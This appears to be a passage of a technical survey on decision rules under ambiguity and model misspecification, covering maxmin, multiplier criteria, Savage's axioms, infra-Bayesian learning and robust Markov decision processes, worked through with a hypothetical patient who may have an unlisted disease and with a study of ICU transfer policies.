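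*Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (Sevim and Felder, 2022) explains the difference by how much each action's expected utility varies. Suppose a healthy patient's utility is 100 without treatment and 90 with it, because of side effects, and a sick patient's is 50 without treatment and 80 with it. If the probability of disease is between 0.1 and 0.4, expected utility is between 80 and 95 without treatment and between 86 and 89 with it. At the midpoint of the probability range, both are 87.5. Treatment works like insurance because it narrows the range of expected utility, so a doctor who dislikes ambiguity chooses to treat.

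Now suppose the patient is certainly sick and the treatment may fail. Success is worth 80, failure 20 and no treatment 50. If the failure rate is between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected value of treatment is between 38 and 62. The midpoint again equals the value of no treatment, but a doctor who dislikes ambiguity now chooses no treatment because its value is known.

Ambiguity favours referral over treatment for the invented patient, even though the doubt is about the diagnosis, because the value of treating for A varies by 30 points over the range of u and the value of referral varies by only 4. In Berger and colleagues' diagnostic case, treatment protects the patient if the worst is true, but here referral protects the patient against an unknown condition. A designer should therefore compare how much the value of each action varies, whichever kind of doubt is involved.

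Sevim and Felder add the option of testing first. A doctor who dislikes ambiguity about the diagnosis starts testing at a lower level of suspicion, but also starts treating without a test at a lower level. Because both thresholds fall, the doctor may order more tests overall or fewer. Some people also dislike the uncertainty of waiting for a result, which could help explain why few take certain genetic tests.

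### Fear that the model is wrong

Maxmin takes the credal set as given. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a different rule from control engineering, for a decision maker who has one reference model q and fears that it is only roughly right. Their multiplier criterion considers every distribution p, with a penalty for its distance from q:

multiplier value = the minimum, over every p, of (expected utility under p + λ × relative entropy of p from q)

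Relative entropy is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with p here in place of the true probabilities. The rule can be pictured as a game against an opponent who picks p to do as much harm as possible but is penalized for moving it away from q. A high λ makes the penalty large, so the result is close to ordinary expected utility. Lowering λ represents more fear of misspecification.

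Nobody has to search through the distributions, because the minimum has a closed form:

multiplier value = −λ × ln(the sum, over every state, of q × exp(−utility ÷ λ))

For the invented patient, q assigns probability 0.9 to A, 0.1 to B and 0 to U. Referral is worth 70 whether the patient has A or B, so it scores 70 at any λ.

| λ | Score for treating A | Score for referral | Probability of B at the minimum |
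|---|---|---|---|
| No fear of misspecification | 85 | 70 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 82 | 70 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 62 | 70 | 0.94 |

The system refers when λ is below about 15. This result also depends on how the rule measures distance. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a version that uses a measure based on squared differences instead of relative entropy. The score is then the expected utility minus the variance of the utility divided by 2λ, as long as no utility is too far above the average. The utility of treating for A has a variance of 225, so at a λ of 10 treating for A scores about 74, and the system treats instead of referring.

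### A fear that never reaches U

The system that refers at a λ of 10 does so only because of B. If p gives U any probability and q gives it zero, the relative entropy and the penalty are infinite, so the minimum never includes U. As in the original calculation, the value of treating a patient with U has no effect on the scores.

This is easy to miss because the system sometimes refers patients, and referral is right for a patient with U. But suppose the patient has an unlisted disease that looks exactly like A, and the tests rule out B. Then q gives A a probability of 1, and treating for A scores 90 at every λ, so the fear of misspecification doesn't change the decision in the case where it is most needed.

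Giving U a small weight in q changes this. If q gives U a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest nine to one, treating for A scores about 80 when λ is 50 and 52 when λ is 10. With λ at 10, the distribution that attains the minimum gives U a probability of 0.66. But the weight can't be negligible, since one in a million leaves the score at 62 when λ is 10. The designer therefore still has to judge how likely an unknown condition is.

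The system could also model what happens to patients instead of what disease they have. Suppose recovery is worth 100 and failure to recover is worth 0, and q gives a recovery rate of 85% for treatment and 70% for referral. The model already allows for failure, so the minimum can include extra failures caused by a disease nobody has listed. At a λ of 50, treatment scores 66 and referral 46. But with only two outcomes, the action with the higher recovery rate under q wins at every λ. The system would need a reason to trust its recovery rate for treatment less than its rate for referral to become more cautious about treatment.

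### Several models that may all be wrong

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend the multiplier criterion to a set of models, written Q. These "structured" models have some scientific basis, but the decision maker fears that none is correct. The penalty now depends on the distance from p to the nearest of them:

value = the minimum, over every p, of (expected utility under p + λ × the smallest relative entropy of p from any model in Q)

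This equals the lowest multiplier value over the models in Q. The other distributions have no scientific basis of their own, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues compare them to a "protective belt" around the structured models.

Suppose Q contains the distributions with u between 0 and 0.4. At λ = 50, treating for A scores 41 and referral scores 66. Under maxmin the scores were 55 and 66, so the extra caution lowers the score for treatment by 14 points and hardly affects referral. As λ grows without limit, the criterion approaches maxmin. On this account, a person who uses maxmin dislikes not knowing which model is right but doesn't worry that all of them may be wrong.

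The theory uses two kinds of preference. The first is the decision maker's considered judgment, which ranks one action above another only if that action has at least as high a multiplier value under every model. This judgment often can't rank two actions, such as treating and referring, because each does better under some of the models. The second preference must always produce a choice. An axiom called caution makes it favour a guaranteed result over an uncertain one unless the considered judgment supports the uncertain one.

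Because of another axiom, the extension still can't account for a condition that every model omits. If two actions are certain to have the same results under every model, the decision maker must be indifferent between them. So if no model gives U any probability, a treatment worth 10 to patients with U must be considered as good as an otherwise identical one worth −1,000. The theory therefore protects against wrong probabilities for the listed conditions, but it can take U into account only if at least one model gives U some probability.

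Oddly, if λ stays the same, adding a model to Q can only lower an action's score or leave it unchanged, even if the new model fills a serious gap. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that a better set of models might justify less fear, and so a higher λ, but leave the details for later work.

### Fear that depends on the evidence

Choosing λ by hand is unsatisfactory, since a model that has predicted well deserves more trust than one that has predicted badly. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, makes the fear depend on the model's record. The decision maker updates the probabilities of the listed models by Bayes' rule and averages their multiplier values. With λ defined as above, so that a lower value means more fear, the rule is:

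λ = c × number of observations ÷ ln(probability of the record under the best alternative ÷ its probability under the best listed model)

The alternatives come from a much broader set of distributions, and c is a positive constant. If the best listed model predicts almost as well as the best alternative, λ is large and the fear disappears. If a gap in predictive accuracy persists, λ stays low.

Lanzani illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. An agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 90% or that it is 40%. It can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, winning 1 for a correct bet and losing 1 for a wrong one. The 40% hypothesis fits the tosses better, so an ordinary Bayesian agent ends up betting on tails. It expects to gain 0.2 per toss but loses 0.2 on average, when it could have stayed out and lost nothing.

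Under Lanzani's rule, the average gap in fit approaches 0.081 per toss. If c is 0.1, λ settles at about 1.2, and betting on tails scores −0.19, so the agent doesn't bet. If the coin had landed heads 40% of the time, the gap would have shrunk to zero, and the agent would have bet on tails and made money.

Lanzani proves that, in a class of repeated problems, a suitable c makes the agent's long-run average payoff almost as good as what it could guarantee in the worst case, and almost as good as the best possible if one of its models is right. The result requires the same model to fit best whichever action the agent takes, and the suitable c differs between problems. In the coin example, c must be below 0.2, which the agent couldn't work out without knowing something about the coin.

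A misspecified agent whose behaviour settles down ends up using a form of maxmin if its fear of misspecification grows too quickly. If that fear grows too slowly, the agent ends up trusting the best of its wrong models, as in a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

Lanzani's measure would suit a clinic whose model fits many of its patients badly. It would help the invented patient less, because it averages the fit over the whole record. If the model predicts well for 999 patients, one patient with strange results barely changes λ, and the system treats that patient with almost as much confidence as it does the others. The penalty is also still relative entropy, so a condition that every model rules out gets no weight, however badly the models fit.

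## Is it rational to treat unmodelled possibilities by a special rule?

Maxmin, minimax regret and the multiplier criterion all depart from ordinary expected utility. Many economists and philosophers think no such departure is justified. In their view, a system that suspects its list of hypotheses is incomplete should give that suspicion a probability, however rough, and then maximise expected utility.

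### One probability for everything

The main support for this view is a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage started from preferences between acts, where an act leads to a definite result in each possible state of the world. His main axioms set conditions on a person's preferences:

- They rank every pair of acts, and if f ranks above g and g above h, then f ranks above h.
- If two acts have the same results in some states, those states don't affect which act ranks higher. This is the sure-thing principle, which most people break with Ellsberg's urn.
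- The ranking of results doesn't depend on the state in which they occur.
- Which of two events a person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

Anyone who meets these conditions, and a few technical ones, chooses as if they were maximising expected utility, with a single probability for every event and a utility for every result. They don't have to start with probabilities, because their preferences imply them. According to *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024), the economist Milton Friedman followed Savage in rejecting Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty.

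A Bayesian can accept that no real person or machine thinks of every hypothesis. Someone forecasting whether there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 70 years can't list all the surprises that might happen by then. But she can put some probability on "something I haven't thought of", ask whether such surprises would tend to make a cure more or less likely, and adjust her estimate. If she has no idea which, she acts on the estimate she has. She can also expect the estimate to change a lot, and place a high value on learning more. She still has to make a decision if she declines to name a number, because doing nothing is also a choice.

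### Two tickets on a weighted coin

Suppose a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and a buyer doesn't know which. Two tickets are on sale for $0.50 each. One pays $1.10 on heads and the other pays $1.10 on tails. If the chance of heads is p, the heads ticket has an average return of 1.10p − 0.50 dollars, so it loses 6 cents on average if p is 0.4 and gains 16 cents if p is 0.6.

A Bayesian who thinks the two weightings equally likely expects to gain 5 cents from either ticket. A maxmin agent refuses each ticket by itself, because each loses 6 cents on average under one of the weightings, but buys the pair, which costs $1.00 and always pays $1.10. No single probability of heads explains all three choices, because at any probability at least one of the tickets is worth buying by itself.

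Refusing a single ticket can still maximize expected utility. The seller may know the weighting and offer only the ticket that loses. A Bayesian should refuse a ticket once she is more than 73% sure the coin is weighted against it. If the tickets cost $50,000 instead of 50 cents, she might refuse either ticket alone because losing would hurt more than winning would help, but still buy both together.

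Bayesian agents can even behave exactly like maxmin agents. One such agent believes that nature picks the weighting after seeing which ticket she buys, and always picks the worse one for her. Another believes that both coins exist, each with its own copy of her, and cares only about the copy with the worse odds. Both maximise expected utility, so Savage's framework can accommodate the behaviour. But a Bayesian has a reason not to copy the first agent, because she believes in a hostile nature even if the coin has already landed, and no run of good luck changes her mind.

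### The costs of maxmin

Maxmin can rule out almost any action that might end in disaster. Suppose a car journey is worth 10 points, a fatal crash −10,000 and staying at home 0. A maxmin agent stays at home if her credal set includes a crash probability above about one in a thousand. She could argue that accident records justify a much lower upper limit on that probability. But a new technology or an unknown disease may have no such records, and setting the limit then takes the same kind of judgment as choosing a prior.

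Nor is maxmin reliably cautious. It guards against doubt about which distribution is right, but accepts ordinary gambles within each one. Suppose an agent can take a box that contains either 2 or 10 points, at unknown odds, or a gamble that loses 1,000 points with probability 0.99 and wins 99,300 with probability 0.01. The gamble is worth 3 points on average and the box is worth 2 at worst, so the maxmin agent takes the gamble and loses 1,000 points 99 times out of 100. Someone who thought both contents equally likely would expect 6 points from the box and take it. (She would prefer the gamble if she were sure that the box held only 2.)

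A more awkward problem arises when an agent makes a plan and then learns something. Suppose a toss of a second coin, which is fair, decides which of the two tickets is for sale. The agent can commit to buying that ticket before the toss. Her average gain is:

0.5 × (1.10p − 0.50) + 0.5 × (1.10(1 − p) − 0.50) = 0.05

This is 5 cents whatever p is, so a maxmin agent commits. But if she sees the toss first, she knows which ticket is for sale, and she refuses it because it could lose 6 cents on average. She learns nothing about the weighted coin from the toss, yet she rejects a plan she would have accepted before seeing it. If she foresees this, she will turn down a free look at the toss, and even pay up to 5 cents to avoid it.

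Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, object that because there is no useful way to update what this literature calls "beliefs", they have little to do with beliefs as economists understand them. They also explain Ellsberg's results as a misapplied habit. In ordinary life, it makes sense to be wary of bets with unknown odds, because other people can often manipulate the odds. People then carry this wariness into experiments where it doesn't help.

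Their paper prompted a special issue of the journal *Economics and Philosophy*. Defenders of ambiguity aversion replied that Ellsberg's urn is too narrow a test, and that decisions outside the laboratory give better reasons for such preferences. They added that these preferences help explain economic behaviour, whether or not they are rational. In their survey *Decision theory under uncertainty*, Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009) cite the exchange as evidence that the subject still produces "hot debates".

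Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation fits gambling better than medicine. Nobody picks the patient's disease to defeat the doctor's treatment, so suspicion of an opponent is a poor reason to refer the hypothetical patient. If caution is right in this case, it must be because the doctor has so little evidence about U.

### When regulators should plan for the worst

Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, disagrees with Friedman. He accepts that an observer can infer probabilities from anybody's choices, including those of his dogs. But he argues that such a probability may have no basis in evidence, and that a regulator doesn't have to act on it.

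Sunstein defends worst-case planning only in some circumstances. (He calls the rule maximin and applies it to the worst outcome, not the lowest expected utility.) His starting point is three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The decision maker cares very little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that are hardly acceptable.

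The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, the second option is plainly better.

Real precautions usually cost more than $50. Sunstein points out that a regulator who spends a fortune to remove one possible catastrophe may have nothing left to deal with a serious harm that has a 90% chance of happening. He also notes that two favourite examples of earlier writers who recommended the rule, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date. He would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and how much one gives up by choosing the safer option. It makes little sense to ban a new technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year just to avoid a worst-case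 loss of $10 million.

We can ask the same questions about the invented patient. If u lies between 0 and 0.4, the case for maxmin is weak, because referral could be 15 points worse than treating for A and at most 11 points better. But if treating for A were worth −1,000 to a patient with U, its lowest expected utility would be −349, while referral would still give up no more than 15 points. Maxmin would then look much more reasonable.

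Sunstein thinks total ignorance of the probabilities is rare, and a range of possible benefits can be enough to make a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting whatever the odds within that range.

### Small worlds and arbitrary priors

Savage confined his theory to "small worlds", simplified problems with a manageable list of states. He explained this restriction by comparing two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would require a person to consider every possible plan for the rest of their life, in every possible state of the world, before doing anything. He thought this was impossible even for planning a picnic or playing chess.

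One of Savage's examples is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. A list of two states is enough for that decision. He admitted that he couldn't fully explain how people arrive at such simplifications or what justifies them. For the invented patient, a world that contains only A and B is also small. The axioms require a system to be consistent within that world, but they don't determine whether that world is too small.

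Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009) that it can be more rational to break the axioms than to obey them. Without information, any choice of prior is arbitrary, and they think it better to admit this. On their view, rationality involves a compromise between consistency and justification. A doctor who sets u at 0.2 is consistent, but she may have no answer if a colleague asks why she didn't choose 0.1. She may be able to defend a range from 0 to 0.4, but acting on it by maxmin exposes her to the kind of inconsistency seen with the tickets.

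Gilboa and colleagues also find the axioms more compelling when the states are naturally given, like the colours in an urn, than when an analyst has to construct them. Suppose a doctor has three possible actions, each with four possible results, and an analyst defines each state by the result every action would have. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states, and few doctors have firm preferences about bets on them.

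Another objection, from Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2012) in *Rationality of belief*, is that consistency doesn't distinguish rational beliefs from irrational ones. A doctor who is certain that the moon causes every fever can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. A Bayesian can reply that a range of probabilities needs justifying too, since its upper limit can determine whether the patient gets treatment or a referral.

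### Hypotheses that leave part of the world undescribed

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning developed by the mathematicians Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, builds this kind of range into each hypothesis. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy describes it as a way to analyse learning when the true environment may not be in the hypothesis set.

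An ordinary hypothesis gives exact probabilities for everything the system might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, for each action, so it can be precise about some things and leave others open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but the people in the house are harder to predict, and they may react to what the robot did earlier. A credal set can cover their behaviour without a detailed model of it.

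A medical hypothesis of this kind might be that at least 70% of patients like this one recover if treated for A, and at least 60% if referred. The hypothesis does not specify which disease the patient has, so an unlisted disease makes it false only by pushing the recovery rate below one of those limits.

The theory treats learning as a repeated game. In each round, the system chooses an action, and an imaginary opponent chooses any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action. The system then sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. It doesn't know at the start which hypothesis is true. Its performance is measured against this standard:

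value of a hypothesis = the maximum, over every action, of the lowest expected reward that the hypothesis allows

regret after T rounds = T × value of the true hypothesis − total expected reward

Several hypotheses can be true at once. If at least 70% of treated patients recover, then at least 60% do too. In the long run, a system with low regret for both hypotheses will do at least about as well as the stronger hypothesis guarantees.

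The theory also has an update rule that keeps the agent from changing her plan about the tickets. After an ordinary maxmin agent sees how the fair coin landed, she stops considering the ticket that didn't come up. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the value her plan would have had if the coin had landed the other way, and adds it to her later calculations. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls this value an offset.

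Suppose the toss puts the heads ticket on sale, and her plan was to buy either ticket:

- Buying scores 0.5 × (1.10p − 0.50) plus an offset of 0.5 × (1.10(1 − p) − 0.50), which is 0.05 for every p.
- Refusing scores 0 plus the same offset, which is −0.03 at worst.

So she buys the ticket, as planned. To stay consistent, she has to let her decision depend on a ticket that is no longer for sale, which will seem odd to anyone who thinks only the future should matter.

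### A bet against a predictor

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a bet to argue that Bayesian agents need this protection. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with a 0.5 probability that the answer is yes. A predictor chooses which one to ask. The bettor can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

The Bayesian bettor assumes that his choice of answer has no influence on the true answer. He thinks he has an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 dollars per round. But the predictor can foresee both his answers and the true ones. The bettor would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. In all other cases, the predictor asks a question that he will get wrong. His actual average is:

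0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475

A maxmin bettor uses a credal set that leaves open how the predictor chooses the question. Whatever answers she might give, the set contains a distribution in which the predictor picks a question she gets wrong, if there is one. Betting is therefore worth −0.475 in the worst case. Declining is worth 0, so she declines.

The obvious Bayesian reply is that the bettor should have modelled the predictor. Suppose he starts with a 1% probability that the predictor is working against him, and otherwise thinks the questions are chosen fairly. Each loss multiplies the odds of a hostile predictor by 1.5, and each win halves them. He should stop betting once that probability passes about 9.5%, which takes six rounds if he loses them all, or about 20 rounds on average. By then he has lost about $9, a modest price for learning that he faces an opponent.

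The essay's answer is that such a model may be unattainable. If the predictor has a perfect model of the bettor, the bettor can't have a perfect model of the predictor, because that model would have to contain a perfect model of himself. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a related difficulty for two learning players. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some set. But a strategy that does well against everything in the set may not itself be in the set, so at least one player may face an opponent that their hypotheses exclude.

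This answer is only partly convincing. The bettor only needs to have considered the possibility "I lose three times out of four", which is enough to make him stop even without a perfect model. The maxmin bettor needs some foresight too, because somebody had to leave the predictor's choice open in her credal set. The real advantage of the credal set is that leaving the choice open takes less foresight than describing every way the predictor might make it.

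Readers of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* raise another possibility: keeping Bayesian beliefs and changing only the decision theory. In updateless decision theory, for example, an agent chooses a whole policy before making any observations. That would deal with plans that change over time, but it wouldn't supply a hypothesis the agent lacks.

### How strong are the guarantees?

Appel and Kosoy prove that, for some classes of problems, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the average regret per round falls to about a tenth. Their methods take too much computation for practical use. Kosoy and Pathak found a fast method with similar regret for one special case, in which rewards and hypotheses are linear and the sets of actions and outcomes are balls. They also showed that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard,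 so a fast method for them almost certainly doesn't exist.

These results still require a true hypothesis in the set. This condition is easier to satisfy when a hypothesis can leave things out, but the more it leaves open, the less useful its guarantee is. At the extreme, "anything may happen" is always true, but a system that knows only this has no useful guarantee.

Low regret also doesn't rule out foolish behaviour. Suppose the only true hypothesis is that a useless drug lowers each patient's score by 5 points, and that other causes may lower it by up to 50. The best the system can guarantee is a loss of at most 50 points per patient, by never giving the drug. If other causes do no harm, a system that gives everybody the drug loses only 5 points per patient, which is 45 better than the guarantee, even though it harms every patient. A sensible algorithm probably wouldn't do this, but a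 bound on regret alone doesn't prevent it.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems in which the state doesn't change. In one test, the agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The chance of a win can change at every step, but it stays between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second. The agent always chooses the second machine, which guarantees an average chance of winning of at least 0.4.

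The infra-Bayesian agent did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination. But a Bayesian who spread probability evenly over the ranges would also choose the second machine, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second machine even if the first kept paying more. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an opponent might be making the first machine look attractive. If there is no opponent, and the machines pay 0.7 and 0.4 forever, the agent gives up 0.3 per round and still has no regret by the theory's measure.

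In a second test, one machine gives a reward more often than the other, but in "risky" worlds it also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. The table shows results for agents that always took the action that looked best.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
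|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

With the right prior, the Bayesian agent did as well as the infra-Bayesian one in risky worlds and far better in safe ones. With a badly wrong prior, it did far worse, but the prior had to be quite extreme for this to happen. Choosing the higher-reward machine gains 0.4 points per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, a Bayesian who knows which machine has the higher reward should avoid it if the probability of a risky world is above 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 9.6), or 4%.

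The agent also chose correctly in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. The agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this test didn't involve a missing hypothesis.

### Where the two sides agree and differ

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates choices that every distribution in a credal set supports from choices that need a further rule. If every distribution favours the same action, a Bayesian and a maxmin agent will both take it, as long as the Bayesian's probability lies within the range. For the invented patient, the two approaches compare as follows:

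| What the doctor can defend about u | Expected utility | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.2 | Treat for A | Treat for A |
| Between 0.3 and 0.4 | Refer | Refer |
| Between 0 and 0.4, with a best guess of 0.2 | Treat for A | Refer |
| Between 0 and 0.4, with a best guess of 0.3 | Refer | Refer |

The Bayesian and maxmin rules differ only when the range includes the threshold of about 0.23 and the Bayesian's best guess is below it. In that case, a doctor with a reason for her best guess should use it, since maxmin would ignore that evidence. If she picked 0.2 only because she needed a number for the calculation, the better choice depends on how much the treatment could harm a patient with U and how much worse off referral would leave a patient with A.

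The two sides also differ in how they value information. A Bayesian never pays to avoid a free test result that does no harm in itself, but a maxmin agent may, unless she commits to a plan in advance or updates as infra-Bayesian agents do. Neither approach protects a patient with a condition that nobody has allowed for.

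## How should a system plan many steps ahead with incomplete models?

The choices so far have mostly been one-off decisions to treat, test or refer. In practice, a doctor sees the patient again the next day and can correct a mistake, but small errors in a model can also add up over time.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a list of states, such as "ill" and "recovered"
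- a list of actions
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action
- rewards, which are numbers for how good each step is
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value V of a state is the expected total of discounted rewards from there on under the best policy, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

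V(s) = the maximum, over every action, of (expected reward + γ × expected V of the next state)

The values depend on one another, so a system can start with any guesses and recalculate them all repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If γ is 0.95, less than 1% of the original error is left after 100 rounds.

Suppose a patient on treatment has a 30% chance of recovering each day and a 10% chance of deteriorating, and otherwise stays ill. Recovery is worth 100, deterioration is worth 0, and the system can refer the patient at any time for a value of 70. Ignoring discounting, the value of continued treatment is V = 30 + 0.6V, which makes V 75, so the system treats. But if the daily chance of deterioration is really 15%, then V = 30 + 0.55V, which makes V about 67, and the system should have referred the patient. An error of five percentage points in the daily chance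 overstates the value of treatment by more than eight points because the patient faces that chance every day.

### Planning for the worst probabilities

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a range of allowed ones, called an uncertainty set. The system then applies the maxmin rule at every step:

V(s) = the maximum, over every action, of the minimum, over the allowed transition probabilities, of (expected reward + γ × expected V of the next state)

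If the daily chance of deterioration could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, the robust system plans for 15% and refers the patient.

Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), trace the idea back to 1973. It became an active field in the mid-2000s. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes a 2005 approach by Iyengar, and independently by Nilim and El Ghaoui, in which an imaginary opponent picks the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. This assumption is called rectangularity because the choices can be combined freely, just as any allowed width of a rectangle can go with any allowed height.

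Rectangularity can make the worst case worse than anything that could really happen. Suppose the same drug treats the early and late stages of a disease. In patients sensitive to the drug, it works 90% of the time in the early stage but only 50% of the time in the late one. In other patients, the figures are 60% and 80%. The drug therefore gets 45% of sensitive patients and 48% of the others through both stages. A rectangular model combines the worst figure for each stage, 0.6 × 0.5, and predicts 30%. If referral succeeds 40% of the time, a system planning for the worst case refers the patient, although the drug is better for both kinds of patient.

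Designers accept this because the alternatives are hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard. The best policy may also depend on the whole history. For example, a system that knows one of two sets of probabilities applies throughout can try an action, see what happens and adjust.

The equation still works when the probabilities for different actions in the same state are linked, so that the opponent must choose them together, as long as the choices in different states are independent and the set is convex. Grand-Clément proves that, for convex sets, this is the weakest condition under which the equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes another generalisation,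 r-rectangularity, which, unlike this one, needs an assumption about the rewards.

*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that rectangularity is also connected to consistent planning. The maxmin agent with the weighted coin agreed to buy whichever ticket a fair toss put on sale, then refused it after the toss. Her credal set was not rectangular, because the coin had the same weighting whichever ticket came up. A rectangular set would allow the weighting to be bad for her in both cases. Her worst case would then be a loss of 6 cents even when she evaluated the plan before the toss, so she would never agree to it. This would make her consistent, but she would turn down a plan that gains 5 cents on average whatever the coin's weighting.

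The same paper also covers problems where a policy's score is its long-run average reward. These are harder because they have no discount factor to guarantee that the errors shrink each round.

### When to move a patient to intensive care

Moving a patient from a ward to intensive care before they deteriorate may save their life, but beds are scarce. In *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) modelled this decision using about 175,000 admissions to 21 hospitals in Northern California. In their model, each ward patient is at one of ten severity levels, based on a risk score that the hospitals update every six hours. In these records, 48% of the patients who crashed on the ward died.

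Under fairly general assumptions, the best policy is to transfer every patient at or above some severity level. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that this level is never higher under the robust policy than under the ordinary one, so the robust policy transfers at least as many patients.

They then simulated a whole hospital to see what happens when the estimated probabilities are slightly wrong.

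| Errors in the transition probabilities | Relative change in mortality |
|---|---|
| 20 random draws from the 95% confidence intervals | At most 8.8% |
| Worst case in the smallest uncertainty set | Up 18% to 23% |
| Worst case in a larger set | Up 40% to 50% |
| Worst case in a rectangular set | Up 40% to 50% |

The errors in the smallest set were only about one in 10,000. Random errors partly cancel out, but worst-case errors all push in the same direction, so the usual practice of testing a policy on a few random variations can make it look safer than it is.

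Grand-Clément and colleagues think the rectangular worst case is unlikely, because it puts the chance of death at the top of its range and the chance of recovery at the bottom at all ten severity levels at once. They prefer sets in which eight shared factors determine the probabilities at all ten levels, since the same features of a disease probably affect patients at neighbouring levels. The first two worst cases in the table come from sets of this kind. But the larger of these two sets raised mortality as much as the rectangular set did, so rectangularity can't be the only source of pessimism.

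Caution can lead a hospital to transfer more patients to intensive care or fewer, depending on whether the designer is more worried about the patient or about running out of beds. In the model of a single patient, the ordinary policy transfers patients from level six upwards and the robust policy from level five. In the hospital simulation, these policies transfer 10.2% and 27.1% of patients, respectively. But suppose the hospital wants to keep the average occupancy of intensive care at or below 72%. By the ordinary estimates, it can transfer patients from level five. In the worst case, occupancy would then be 74.0%, compared with 71.9% for level six, so a cautious hospital would choose level six and transfer fewer patients.

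### States missing from the model

A robust model protects against wrong probabilities for the states on its list. It can partly allow for an unlisted disease if the disease only causes extra deaths within the allowed range. But it can't plan for a state that isn't on the list, however large the uncertainty set is. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that robust planning needs roughly correct probabilities everywhere, so somebody must already have observed every failure the plan is supposed to avoid.

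Dietterich gives two old reasons why no model of actions can be complete. The first is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to work. A car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also needs a tail pipe with no potato in it. The second is that nobody can list all the consequences of an action.

He also describes making worst-case planning less extreme by giving the imaginary opponent a budget. In one version, the opponent may multiply the probability of each transition by some number, but the product of these numbers along any path must stay below a limit. If the limit is 10, the best policy against this opponent is the one with the highest average reward in its worst 10% of outcomes. So a planner who wants to avoid very bad outcomes also gets some protection against errors in the model. But as with the multiplier criterion, the opponent cannot send a patient to a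 state that is impossible under the model.

### A treatment trial with a stopping rule

Because the doctor in the hypothetical case can change course, she can also start treating for A, watch the patient closely, and refer them if they don't improve by a set day.

Suppose this trial is worth 83 on average to a patient with a listed condition. That is two points less than treating for A without a stopping rule, because of the extra monitoring and an occasional unnecessary stop. For a patient with U, the trial is worth 50 if the doctor notices the failure in time and 10 if she doesn't. If d is the chance that she notices in time, the values are:

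| Plan | Patient has A or B | Patient has U |
|---|---|---|
| Treat for A without a stopping rule | 85 | 10 |
| Treatment trial | 83 | 10 + 40d |
| Refer | 70 | 60 |

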